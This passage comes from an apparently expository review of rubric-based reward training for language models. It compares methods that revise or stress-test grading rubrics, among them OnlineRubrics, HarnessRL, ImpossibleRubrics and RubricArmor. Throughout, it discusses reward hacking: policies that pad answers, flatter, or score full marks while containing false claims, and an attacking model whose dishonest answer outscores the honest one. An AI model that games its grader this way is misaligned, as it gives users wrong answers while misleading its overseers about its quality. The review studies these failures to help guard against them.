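Some criteria conflict because people want different things. A pharmacist may want every caveat about ibuprofen, while a patient wants two sentences. If a rubric includes both sets of criteria and the judge counts them, the result may favor whoever contributed more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "normative smuggling" for cases where a model replaces a user's reasons with its own criteria and presents the result as neutral.

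Pan and colleagues applied fixed rules to human ratings, with no model as judge, to study how people's criterion scores relate to their overall preferences. Their first dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 pairs of answers. Four people compared each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and chose an overall favourite. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four had a graduate degree in a relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers.

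When the dominance rule used a rater's own criterion scores, it contradicted that rater's overall preference in only 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). When it used the average of the other three raters' scores, it contradicted the same preferences in 780 comparisons (28.8%). Averaging doesn't explain the difference, because the rate was similar with a single other rater's scores (29.9%, on a slightly smaller set).

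A judge could therefore apply the rule perfectly to scores from reasonable people and still contradict another person in more than a quarter of these comparisons. The 0.6% may overstate how well the rule works, because people who already have a favourite may adjust their criterion scores to match. The 28.8% includes ordinary rating mistakes as well as differences in values.

A few cases give more direct evidence that raters had different priorities. In seven of the 23 pairs where all four raters saw the same conflict, the raters disagreed on which answer was better overall. In four of those seven, raters who gave identical scores on all three criteria still preferred different answers. They must have weighed the criteria differently or cared about something outside them.

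The second dataset, HUMAINE, comes from *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). In the study, 23,404 people in the US and UK chatted with two anonymous models at once and compared them overall and on four criteria: task performance, communication style, smoothness of interaction, and trust and safety. Preferences varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. These differences show that groups prefer different models, but not that they weigh the four criteria differently.

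Pan and colleagues used 30,425 of these comparisons to test a partial statement of priorities. Dominance alone determined the winner in 78.0% of them. They then required each criterion's weight to be between 0.20 and 0.40, so that no criterion could count more than twice as much as another. This settles any conflict of three criteria against one, because the three together weigh at least 0.60 and the fourth at most 0.40. If two criteria conflict with one and the fourth is tied, the responses can still tie overall, because the two criteria may weigh 0.20 each and the one opposing them 0.40.

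The limits added 756 verdicts and raised coverage to 80.5%. When the person had an overall preference, the new verdicts contradicted it 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for dominance verdicts, which need no priority. People usually agreed with the three criteria, but the added verdicts were less reliable.

A second version allowed trust and safety a weight of up to 0.55, so there was no winner when that criterion alone opposed the other three. This removed 225 comparisons and left 498. Pan and colleagues' counts imply that people had rejected the three-criterion side in 14 of the removed comparisons (6.2%) and 14 of the remaining ones (2.8%). People may therefore give trust and safety extra weight, but this is based on only 28 rejections.

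Inferring people's priorities from their earlier choices worked less well. For each of 80 MultiPref raters, Pan and colleagues looked for weightings that fitted up to four earlier choices between conflicting answers. They found none for two of the raters. The method added 110 verdicts on later comparisons. The rater had a preference in 106 of these, and the verdict contradicted it in 16 (15.1%).

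### What might this mean for training?

None of these evaluation studies trained a policy on the verdicts it examined, so their relevance to training is an inference from how the reward works.

Under implicit aggregation, any priority the judge adds affects its overall mark, and so which answers GRPO reinforces. Training with a judge that counts the criteria an answer meets should therefore produce much the same policy as training with an equal-weight sum, and judges with different priorities should produce different policies from the same rubric.

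There are reasons to doubt both predictions. The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues label some criteria as essential and others as optional, whereas the TradeoffBench prompts gave no priorities. A judge that gives marks out of ten can also leave the conflict unresolved by giving two answers the same mark, which a forced choice doesn't allow. Pairwise rewards are closer to the evaluations. The method in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) rewards each answer according to the share of comparisons it wins within its group. It judges one criterion at a time, partly because when the judge gives one verdict on the whole rubric, differences on other criteria can outweigh a difference in, say, originality.

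The judge's own priorities may also be better than a fixed sum, which lets a response make up for failing a vital criterion by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared these two ways of combining criteria while keeping the criteria and the optimiser the same. But a difference in overall scores can't show how a judge resolved particular conflicts or whether the policy learned the judge's choices.

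A direct test would use conflicts that a program can check, such as a 30-word limit against an explanation of every class of blood pressure tablet. Researchers would first measure which side each of several judges favours, then choose two judges with opposite preferences. With each judge, they would train policies on three versions of the rubric:

- one criterion for each side and no stated priority;
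- the same requirements, with one side split into three overlapping criteria;
- one criterion for each side, with a statement of which matters more.

Each judge would give one overall mark, and each version would need several random seeds. Other runs would instead use an equal-weight sum of program-checked verdicts, to show what happens without a judge's priorities. The starting policy should produce both kinds of answer about equally often, because its initial tendencies can otherwise decide the outcome. After training, a program would count the two kinds of answer on new prompts.

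If policies learn a judge's priorities, the first version should produce mostly short answers with one judge and mostly detailed answers with the other. If judges favour the side with more criteria, the second version should shift both policies towards the side with three. If the two policies give similar answers under the third version, stating a priority is enough to override the judges' own. If their answers still differ, developers would have to enforce the priority outside the judge, for example with fixed weights or a gate.

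## Can a rubric be corrected from the failures of the policy it trains?

A rubric can often be corrected from the failures of the policy it trains, but the gains are modest. Several methods revise the rubric during training, using the policy's answers to find the rubric's faults. Policies trained this way usually score a few points above policies trained on a fixed rubric, including on some tests with answer keys. It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the corrections, because most of these methods also change other parts of training. The experiment that best isolated a single edit had mixed results.

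### The common loop

The methods follow roughly the same six steps, shown here with the ibuprofen rubric.

1. Sample answers from the current policy.
2. Find a failure, here the false claim in answer B.
3. Decide whether the rubric caused it. Here it did, because none of the three criteria concerns false claims. If the rubric had such a criterion and the judge wrongly passed answer B, the judge would be at fault.
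4. Edit the rubric, for example by adding "makes no false claims" with weight 5.
5. Check the edit. Rescoring the same answers gives A 0.87 and B 0.53, where before they tied at 0.8.
6. Continue training with the new rubric.

Rezaei and colleagues call their version OnlineRubrics. Later systems include *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), MetaRubric (Fan and Yoon) and HarnessRL (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They differ most in what they can change and how they check each change.

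| Method | Source of evidence | What it can change | Check on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Pairs of answers from two policies | Adds criteria | None beyond merging duplicates |
| RubricEM | Several attempts at one question | Adds and drops criteria | Drops criteria that no longer separate attempts |
| AMARIS | A report on each answer, and records of earlier steps | Any criterion or weight | The editing model consults earlier edits |
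| MetaRubric | Failure rates for groups of criteria | Weights and wording | Agreement with reference verdicts on held-out answers |
| HarnessRL | Verdicts on each criterion over time | Any criterion or weight, hints, choice of tasks | Measures the effect on the current policy's answers |
| RubricOpt | Benchmark results | Wording | Fixed rules about the text |

### Adding criteria from pairs of answers

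OnlineRubrics adds new criteria without changing the existing ones. For each prompt, it samples eight answers from the current policy and eight from a second policy, which is either the starting policy or the one from the previous step. The model o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into criteria with positive weights. It is instructed to look for reward hacking and to write only criteria that come from one of the two answers. A second step merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria, and the policy update uses the enlarged rubric.

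For the two limewater answers that tied on full marks, the model could add one criterion that penalizes the irrelevant remark about solubility and another that rewards the claim that the test is specific to carbon dioxide. That claim is false, so the second criterion would reward an error. Comparing two answers shows where they differ, but the model still has to know which one is right.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics and compared several ways of adding to them. *Universal requirements* are a fixed set of general criteria that apply to every prompt. The GPQA Diamond figures come from models trained on science and mathematics questions, and the other figures come from models trained on general questions.

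| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Plus universal requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% | 36.6% |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Plus pairs with the starting policy | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% | 37.6% |
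| Plus pairs with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

The largest gain over the human-written rubrics is 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, but the same policy gains only 2.4 points after the adjustment for length, so longer answers probably explain much of the raw gain. The GPQA gain of 1.9 points is about four questions out of 198.

The pairs also did better than single answers, which Rezaei and colleagues attribute to the comparison. But the single-answer method gave the model only answers from the starting policy, while the pairs also included answers from the current policy. Part of the advantage may therefore come from showing the model what the policy had begun to do wrong. A single-answer run that used the current policy's answers would separate the two explanations.

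The added criteria most often concerned transparent, reproducible reasoning. Other common themes were practicality (8.3%), resistance to gaming (7.7%) and clear organisation (6.6%). One added criterion requires a response that "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". This targets the padding that rubric training often produces, but it is vague because it doesn't define how much detail is too much.

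In one published example, OnlineRubrics added 13 criteria worth 43 points to an expert's rubric that had 20 criteria worth 51 points. The question was about making a chemical compound. One new criterion requires the plan to start from the chemical named in the question. An original criterion already required this, so the requirement's total rose from 5 points to 9, though the new version allows exceptions that the original doesn't. Another new criterion rewards a concise answer, while others reward an economic analysis and advice on larger-scale production. The merging step compares the new criteria only with one another, so it can't remove overlaps with the original rubric.

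### Dropping criteria that no longer separate answers

DR Tulu (Shao et al., 2025) trains deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, using a rubric that also changes during training. According to Wu and colleagues, DR Tulu selects the criteria that best distinguish the current answers in a batch. Li and colleagues extend this from the final report to four stages of the work: planning, research, review and the answer itself.

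In RubricEM, the judge compares several attempts at the same question and writes criteria for each stage. It stores these criteria, reuses those that still separate good attempts from poor ones, and removes the rest. Criteria from the original training data still apply to the final answer. The agent also writes criteria for itself while planning, but the judge never scores an attempt against those, so the agent can't earn reward by writing easy criteria.

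Removing a criterion that every attempt meets reduces the judge's work and has no immediate effect on a GRPO update. But if some later attempts fail the requirement, the rubric will no longer reward the ones that meet it. A rule that removes only criteria every attempt meets would also keep a criterion that separates attempts for the wrong reason, for example because the judge gives credit to reports that praise themselves.

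Li and colleagues trained an agent with 8 billion parameters that averaged 55.5 on four tests of long answers, the best result among the open models they compared. In their controlled comparison, the baseline was GRPO with evolving criteria for the final answer only. Scoring each stage separately improved the average, as did training the agent to write reusable lessons from earlier attempts, and combining the two improved it most. Because the baseline already used evolving criteria, the comparison does not test whether they do better than fixed ones. Li and colleagues instead cite the DR Tulu study as evidence that evolving criteria catch failures that fixed criteria miss.

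### Keeping a record of earlier edits

A method that revises the rubric using only the current answers can undo its own corrections. It might drop a criterion because every answer meets it, then add it again when the fault it penalized returns. AMARIS keeps a memory of the whole run to try to prevent this.

After the judge scores an answer, a model writes a report on it that covers

- signs of reward hacking;
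- whether the performance is normal for this stage of training;
- how the rubric may have encouraged the behaviour;
- what the policy should learn next;
- anything else worth noting.

Another model summarises the reports for each step. Before an edit, the system retrieves the latest summaries and searches the memory for similar failures and earlier edits. The editing model then corrects a fault, raises the standard or leaves the rubric as it is. It can create, reword, delete, reweight, merge or split criteria. All this happens while training continues, so the judge may score answers with a rubric one version out of date.

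Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the science and medical prompts from Gunjal and colleagues, among others. "Best other method" is the highest score among their baselines.

| Training method | GPQA Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.0 | 22.7 |
| Fixed rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues | 37.6 | 31.2 |
| Best other method | 38.8 | 33.0 |
| AMARIS, one rubric for all prompts | 41.1 | 35.6 |
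| AMARIS, a rubric for each prompt | 41.6 | 36.0 |

The shared rubric did almost as well as the separate ones, even though AMARIS wrote it from the first batch of answers, without any prepared criteria. The reported standard deviations, between 0.4 and 1.2 for these scores, come from testing the same trained model five times, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

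### Changing weights and wording

MetaRubric adds no requirements of its own during training. It changes how much the existing ones count and how clearly they read. Each training prompt has a twin that differs in one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, so Fan and Yoon can sort criteria by whether that fact affects them, as well as by importance. At the end of each stage, the method measures how often the policy fails each group of criteria and adjusts the group's weight:

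new weight = old weight × exp(0.1 × (group's failure rate − average failure rate))

If the policy fails one group 70% of the time and the average failure rate is 40%, that group's weight rises by about 3%. In the HealthBench configuration, the total adjustment can't exceed 20%, and a less important criterion can't outweigh a more important one of the same type. These limits protect the author's priorities but make each correction small. A higher weight can't help when no sampled answer meets the criterion, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

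A model can also propose clearer wording for a criterion. The new wording takes effect only if it moves the judge's verdicts more than 0.02 closer to a reference panel's on 20 held-out cases and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed. The method revised 4,727 of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria (45.2%), and the average criterion grew from 41 words to 46. So many revisions are hard to reconcile with the stated limit of one proposed revision per stage, unless the limit applies to each prompt separately.

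Training a 4-billion-parameter policy with MetaRubric raised its accuracy score on the hardest HealthBench conversations from 8.83 to 13.02, while GRPO with a fixed rubric raised it to 10.56. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with an answer key, the score rose from 52.6% to 78.4% with MetaRubric and to 72.4% with GRPO. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't revise the rubric, scored 13.28 and 76.6%, so changing the optimiser helped about as much as MetaRubric on the HealthBench test.

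MetaRubric also changes the scoring, with the checks against vacuous credit and an extra reward for answers from which a small model can recover the relevant facts. When Fan and Yoon kept those scoring changes but froze the rubric's wording and weights, the HealthBench score fell by 3.17 points to 9.85, slightly below ordinary GRPO. This suggests that revising the rubric matters, but they trained only once in each setting.

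### Deciding whether the rubric is at fault

Editing the rubric makes sense only if the rubric caused the failure. HarnessRL sorts criteria by how the current answers score on them and by what happened earlier in training.

- A *blind* criterion is one that no answer meets, now or earlier in the run. The policy may not know how to meet it, so the system adds hints to the prompt, such as an example answer, and later removes them.
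- A *saturated* criterion is one that every answer has met for some time. When many of a task's criteria are saturated, the system samples that task less often and gives each sample more weight to compensate.
- A *spurious* criterion separates the answers, but for a reason unrelated to quality, such as length or flattery. Only this label leads directly to a rubric edit, although the system may also tighten or delete other criteria along the way.

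To measure how common these failures are, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rank the answers in each group without seeing the rubric. Its rankings agreed with the consensus of two human annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. By the end of GRPO training on fixed rubrics, the reward ordered only 38.4% of answer pairs as Claude did. It tied 27.6% of pairs and gave the answers in the other 34.0% different scores that didn't match Claude's ranking, including 19.8% in reverse order. With HarnessRL, agreement rose to 48.9%, so the signal was still missing or misleading for more than half of the pairs.

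Editing only the rubric can reduce one problem while making another worse. When Wang and colleagues ran AMARIS in the same setting, the share of pairs that were spurious fell from 34.0% to 29.7%, but the share that tied at a low score rose from 12.0% to 13.3%. One likely reason is that the policy could not meet the stricter criteria.

They also compared training results for a 4-billion-parameter policy, using the same starting rubrics, judge and number of steps for every method. The scores are averages over five domains and three seeds, at each method's best checkpoint. AMARIS++ adds hints and task sampling to AMARIS.

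| Training method | Held-out prompts, original rubrics | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 57.8 | 43.9 |
| AMARIS | 60.9 | 46.5 |
| AMARIS++ | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| HarnessRL, rubric edits only | 61.2 | 47.2 |
| HarnessRL | 64.5 | 49.8 |
| HarnessRL without measuring changes first | 59.5 | 45.9 |

Revising the rubric without hints or task sampling added about three points on both measures. Most of the full system's advantage disappeared when it accepted changes without first measuring their effects. Those changes included hints as well as rubric edits, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from checking the rubric edits.

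RubricOpt has a simpler rule for deciding whether the rubric or the policy is at fault. Its rubric has eight pairs of clauses, and each pair describes what to prefer and what to avoid. The policy reads feedback on its own benchmark answers and traces each recurring failure to a clause. That clause may be changed only if it is incomplete. If it already states the requirement in full, the failure is put down to the policy not having learned it.

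A program then applies fixed rules to each proposed edit. For example, the new clause must keep at least 60% of the old one's content words, and it can't mention a benchmark. In the first round, the program rejected a new version of the clause about checking one's work because it dropped part of the original meaning. In one round, the program rejected a draft after a model auditing the proposed edits had approved all eight of its clauses. The program checks form more strictly than the model does, but it can't determine whether new wording will improve training.

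### A criterion that came and went

Wang and colleagues traced one randomly chosen task through training. The task was a question about which properties of cellulose filter paper make it suitable for analytical and clinical use. Some of the criteria concern coupling chemistry, the reactions that attach other molecules to the paper.

| Step | What the system found | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
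| 30 | A spurious criterion | Replaced it with criteria on hydroxyl groups and coupling chemistry |
| 55 | No answer named the coupling reaction | Added hints to the prompt |
| 130 | Answers now named it, and the task was saturated | Removed the hints, sampled the task less often, merged two other criteria and deleted the one on naming the reaction |
| 260 | One blind and one spurious criterion | Added a critique of earlier answers, deleted a criterion on sensitivity and restored both coupling-chemistry criteria |
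| 280 | Naming the reaction was now spurious | Cut both coupling-chemistry criteria to one point and added a two-point criterion on filter grades |
| 440 | The hydroxyl criterion was saturated | Sampled the task less often and added a criterion on natural versus engineered properties |

The system introduced the criterion about naming the reaction, deleted it, brought it back and reduced its weight 20 steps later. Each change was a reasonable response to the answers at that point. Deleting the criterion at step 130 did no immediate harm because every answer met it, but it removed any reward for continuing to do so. Once the criterion returned, the policy could earn credit by mentioning the reaction without explaining why it mattered, which may be why the system soon labelled the criterion spurious.

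Between steps 130 and 260, the average reward fell from 100 to 32.8. Over the same period, Claude's rating of quality, made without the rubric, rose from 58.1 to 61.0. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training had collapsed.

Such reversals seem rare in HarnessRL, though the reported rate could understate how common slow ones are. By the end of training, only 1.6% of accepted rubric edits undid an earlier edit to the same criterion, compared with 18.2% for AMARIS++. An edit counts as a reversal only if the system made the earlier edit within the previous two times it sampled the task. With 8,600 tasks and 512 samples per step, an average task comes up about every 17 steps. The restoration at step 260 came 130 steps after the deletion, so it would probably not count.

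### Problems with a moving rubric

Rewards from different versions of a rubric aren't comparable, as the filter-paper case shows. The same ibuprofen answers that average 0.60 under the original rubric average 0.65 if the developer adds "makes no false claims" with weight 5. If the developer instead adds "explains the interaction for each class of blood pressure tablet" with the same weight, and no answer meets it, the average falls to 0.40.

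This rarely disrupts GRPO itself, because the answers in a group usually share one rubric. MetaRubric is an exception because it groups eight answers to the original prompt with eight answers to an altered version, and each prompt has its own rubric. If the altered prompt's rubric is easier, its answers will tend to get positive advantages and the answers to the original prompt negative ones, regardless of how well each answer responds to its own prompt.

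Each criterion added to a rubric also dilutes the old ones. HarnessRL limits this by rescaling the positive weights to a fixed total after each edit and reserving a constant share for certain original criteria, whose wording the system can't change. Its edits also fell from 1,240 in the first 100 steps to 140 in the last 100. OnlineRubrics doesn't limit weights this way, but its published algorithm starts a new list of additions each time it samples a prompt, so additions don't accumulate when a prompt is sampled again.

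The editing model may also miss the same faults as the judge. In MetaRubric's HealthBench runs, GPT-5.4-mini scores the answers, proposes new wording, reviews its meaning and supplies the reference verdicts. If it misreads a criterion, it may repeat the mistake in all four steps. HarnessRL likewise uses one model, gemma-4-31B-it, as both judge and editor. Revision can still help, since comparing answers directly may reveal a fault that the model missed when checking them against a list. But a developer needs outside evidence to know whether that has happened.

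Wang and colleagues had three annotators review 200 of HarnessRL's accepted rubric edits, and a majority judged that 82.5% addressed the fault the system had identified. The 4-billion-parameter policy also scored 46.5% on medical exam questions, compared with 40.5% after training on fixed rubrics, and 35.4% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 29.3%. Because these tests have answer keys, a bias shared by the judge and the editor can't directly inflate the scores.

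The policy can exploit a new criterion just as it exploited the old ones. A criterion against "over-enumeration" might lead it to write the same list as a paragraph. More frequent checks would detect this sooner, but OnlineRubrics passes through its training data only three times, so it can review the criteria for each prompt only twice after first writing them.

### Did the edit help?

The quickest test of an edit is to score the same recorded answers with the old rubric and the new one. Because the answers don't change, any difference beyond the judge's random variation must come from the edit. HarnessRL accepts an edit to a spurious criterion only if it lowers the group's average score by between 3.1 and 28 points out of 100. The lower limit is the 95th percentile of the differences that Wang and colleagues saw when the judge regraded the same answers. A reworded criterion must also score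 some answers higher than others.

An edit that lowers the average score has removed some credit, but not necessarily the right credit. On this scale, the four ibuprofen answers score 80, 80, 50 and 30. Cutting answer B to 40 for its false claim lowers the average by 10 points, but so does a harmful edit that cuts answer A to 40 and leaves B at 80. Both edits would meet the numerical limits. A stricter test would compare each ranking with one from independent judges or people.

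Changes to a rubric can be tested indirectly, by scoring the policy trained with them against a fixed rubric. Rezaei and colleagues scored every policy on held-out prompts using only the human-written criteria. The average rose from 61.0 with fixed training rubrics to 63.2 with OnlineRubrics on general prompts, and from 39.2 to 41.5 on expert ones. Criteria drawn from single answers did about as well on general prompts, scoring 62.9. Using the same criteria for every policy makes the scores comparable, and the gains show that the new criteria didn't crowd out the original ones. But the scores can't measure improvement on qualities that the original rubric omitted, which the new criteria were meant to cover.

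Fan and Yoon trained a new policy from scratch on MetaRubric's finished rubric. On the hardest HealthBench conversations, it scored 9.04, compared with 13.02 for the policy that trained while the rubric changed. They suggest that the order of the revisions matters, because each one addresses what the policy is getting wrong at the time. A policy trained on the original rubric with ordinary GRPO scored 10.56, so the new policy kept none of the gain from revision. Its lower score may be chance, since there was only one run per setting, but the result provides no evidence that the final wording and weights are better in themselves.

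The cleanest test is a *matched continuation*, which trains two copies of the same policy further, one with the old rubric and one with the new. Chen and colleagues did this for a single edit to the clause on factual grounding, which required facts to come from the given information or from "explicitly sourced common knowledge" instead of just "common knowledge". They didn't use the rubric as a reward. They trained with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, and included the rubric with every pair at the start of training, with none at the end, and with about half overall. They trained both copies on the same pairs in the same order.

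| Test | Before continuing | Old rubric | Edited rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 14.96 | 18.05 | 17.80 |
| MATH-Hard | 64.18 | 63.82 | 63.72 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 6.93 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| WildBench (user requests) | 3.73 | 3.78 | 3.84 |

Extra training accounts for all of the gain of almost three points on BBH after the edit, as the comparison with the copy that kept the old rubric shows. The policy trained with the edited rubric did better than that copy on MT-Bench and slightly better on WildBench, and the other differences were tiny. The edit added only seven words, so large effects were unlikely. The benchmark answers that prompted the edit also overlap with the test items, which could favour the edited version.

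The same design would suit rubric rewards. A developer could save a checkpoint just before editing the rubric, train one copy with the old rubric and one with the new, and repeat this with several seeds. Neither rubric would be a fair final test, because each policy was trained to score well on one of them. Expert ratings made without either rubric would avoid that problem, as would questions with an answer key where the task allows them.

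## What can be fixed before training, or without rewriting the rubric?

A developer can find many of a rubric's faults before training by writing test answers and scoring them with the rubric. In two studies, rubrics repaired this way picked the better of two benchmark answers seven or eight percentage points more often than first drafts did, and policies trained on them usually scored a little higher. A developer can also keep the rubric as written but ignore a random part of it at each training step, which slows reward hacking but doesn't stop it.

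### How easy is a first draft to exploit?

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, attacked model-written rubrics without training a policy. The supplied evidence cannot fully support an answer to their questions, so an honest answer has to say so. One question calls for a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence contains no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on prevention for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. An attacking model that saw the rubric answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

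Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such questions. Depending on which model wrote the rubrics, the attacker found a dishonest answer that scored at least as high as the honest one for 8% to 26% of the questions. Adding safety guidance to the rubric-writing instructions didn't fix the problem. The rates also depend on the model that decides which answers are dishonest. Three versions of that model gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76% for the same 45 rubrics and attacks.

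The attacker never succeeded against any of the 45 rubrics based on a list of which claims the evidence permits and which it doesn't. The checker used the same list, so this result was almost guaranteed, but it shows that a rubric can block these attacks once its author knows what to forbid.

### Learning from good answers

A reference answer is the simplest aid for a rubric writer. In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, giving a model reference answers made its rubrics about as useful for training as physicians' rubrics. A reference answer supplies facts that the model writing the rubric may not know, but a single good answer doesn't show what would make another answer better.

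Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, therefore compare several strong answers. Their argument starts from the exponential tilt, in which b is the weight of the penalty for drift. Let u be an answer's rank by rubric score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let q(u) be its rank by true quality. If there are no ties, the average quality after training is

average quality = ∫ q(u) exp(u/b) du / ∫ exp(u/b) du

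with both integrals running from 0 to 1. At b = 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of answers gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%. Here is the average quality for four possible rubrics at that value of b:

| How the rubric ranks answers | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.90 |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 0.90 |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 0.89 |
| Best and worst tenths swapped | 0.33 |

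Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rubric must separate excellent answers from merely great ones. This matters most under strong training pressure. As b approaches zero, the correct ranking leads to an average quality of 1.00, while reversing the order of the top tenth leads to 0.90. But giving a bad answer a high score does far more damage at any of these pressures, and comparing two great answers may not reveal that error.

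One method starts with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt alone. It uses this rubric to score a pool of answers from stronger models, then has GPT-4.1 turn the differences between the top two into new or sharper criteria. It then repeats the process with the revised rubric. In one medical case, two answers tied until the method added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met.

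The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical prompts. The win rate is against a stronger version of the same model.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
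| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the HealthBench scores, which use physicians' criteria, are better evidence. In longer runs, policies trained on the first-draft rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined much later.

The refined rubrics were still poor at ranking strong answers. They agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 47.9% of pairs of answers from a strong model, up from 40.3% for first drafts, with ties counted as errors. Rubrics refined with four pairs from a single model agreed slightly more often (49.2%), but training on them produced a slightly worse policy, so agreement on strong answers can't fully explain the training results.

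### Searching for bad answers that score well

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a system that searches directly for bad answers with high scores. It repeats four steps for each prompt.

1. An attacking model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while containing a serious defect.
2. The judge scores the answer. If it gets full marks, another model checks that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
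3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The judge scores the same answer again. The system keeps the revision only if the answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name of the capital. The ibuprofen rubric has the same weakness. If Answer B were rewritten in plain language, it would earn all 10 points despite its false claim about taking the tablets an hour apart.

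To measure the quality of a rubric, Yang and colleagues used it to score pairs of benchmark answers and counted how often the better answer scored higher. By this measure, accuracy was 77.1% for RubricArmor's rubrics and 70.1% for first drafts. When the attacker only described possible defects, without writing a full answer, accuracy was 71.7%. On a set of difficult chat questions, rubrics revised from these descriptions were less accurate than the first drafts. Yang and colleagues attribute this to repairs for unconfirmed defects, which penalised valid answers.

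The repaired rubrics were hardly longer (on one benchmark, they grew from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7), so most of the improvement came from better criteria, not more of them. But the same model acts as attacker, defect checker, repairer and reviewer. If it wrongly accepts that an hour's gap between tablets is safe, it won't flag that claim as a defect.

### Is a new criterion necessary?

Repairing a rubric can also add criteria that sound sensible but don't improve answers. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds each rubric from scratch and tests every proposed criterion on two pairs of synthetic answers.

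For one pair, a model writes an answer that meets the proposed criterion, then changes it as little as possible so that it no longer does. The comparison can be unfair. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is "checks the options in at least two separate steps". Removing the steps leaves only "29", which looks worse than the original even though the criterion is needless.

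For the other pair, the model therefore writes the best answer it can without meeting the criterion, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3". It then edits that answer to meet the criterion. Adding two-step checking doesn't improve this answer, so the system rejects the criterion. A new criterion enters the rubric only if meeting it improves the answer in both pairs.

Comparing answers is a better way to tell which version of a rubric is better than reading the rubrics. In one test, a model added a plausible but harmful criterion to HealthBench rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better version 40% of the time by reading the two versions and 91% by comparing answers that satisfied each one. Removing the second pair of answers lowered the accuracy of the finished rubrics from 79.2% to 76.1%.

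Both studies also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their rubrics. They used different models to write the rubrics, so each has its own columns in the table. The win rates are from AlpacaEval and are adjusted for length.

| Rubrics | Accuracy (RubricArmor study) | Win rate | Accuracy (Rubrics on Trial study) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 28.9% | – | 29.1% |
| First drafts | 70.1% | 30.2% | 71.1% | 31.9% |
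| Chasing the Tail | 74.0% | 31.9% | 76.0% | 35.7% |
| The study's own method | 77.1% | 33.6% | 79.2% | 38.5% |

Each new method came first in 13 of 15 comparisons across three policies, but often by a small margin. With Qwen3-4B, for example, Rubrics on Trial scored 43.95% on the same measure, against 43.86% for the next-best method. The win rate for Chasing the Tail differs by almost four points between the two studies, more than either new method's lead over it. The choice of rubric-writing model, or chance, may therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

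The theoretical justification for Rubrics on Trial applies only to ideal training. Yang, Pan and colleagues prove that their comparison of answers ranks rubrics correctly if training ends with the starting policy restricted to full-mark answers. The exponential tilt approaches that policy as the penalty for drift shrinks to zero, provided the starting policy sometimes earns full marks. Real training usually stops far short of this. Because every test answer already meets all the other criteria, the method also can't detect an easy criterion that lets a policy make up for failing a vital one.

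### Rules for human authors

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data company Surge AI has experts write rubrics for training. Three of the paper's rules address missing criteria and vague wording.

- **Restate what the user wants before writing criteria.** In their example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in that language. An author who takes the request literally may reward lists of beginner vocabulary.
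- **Keep together what must be judged together.** Authors usually split criteria as finely as possible, but Mehta and colleagues warn that this can give partial credit to answers that are confidently wrong. Suppose one criterion is "suggests paracetamol" and another is "gives a safe dose". An answer that suggests a dangerous dose of paracetamol still earns credit on the first.
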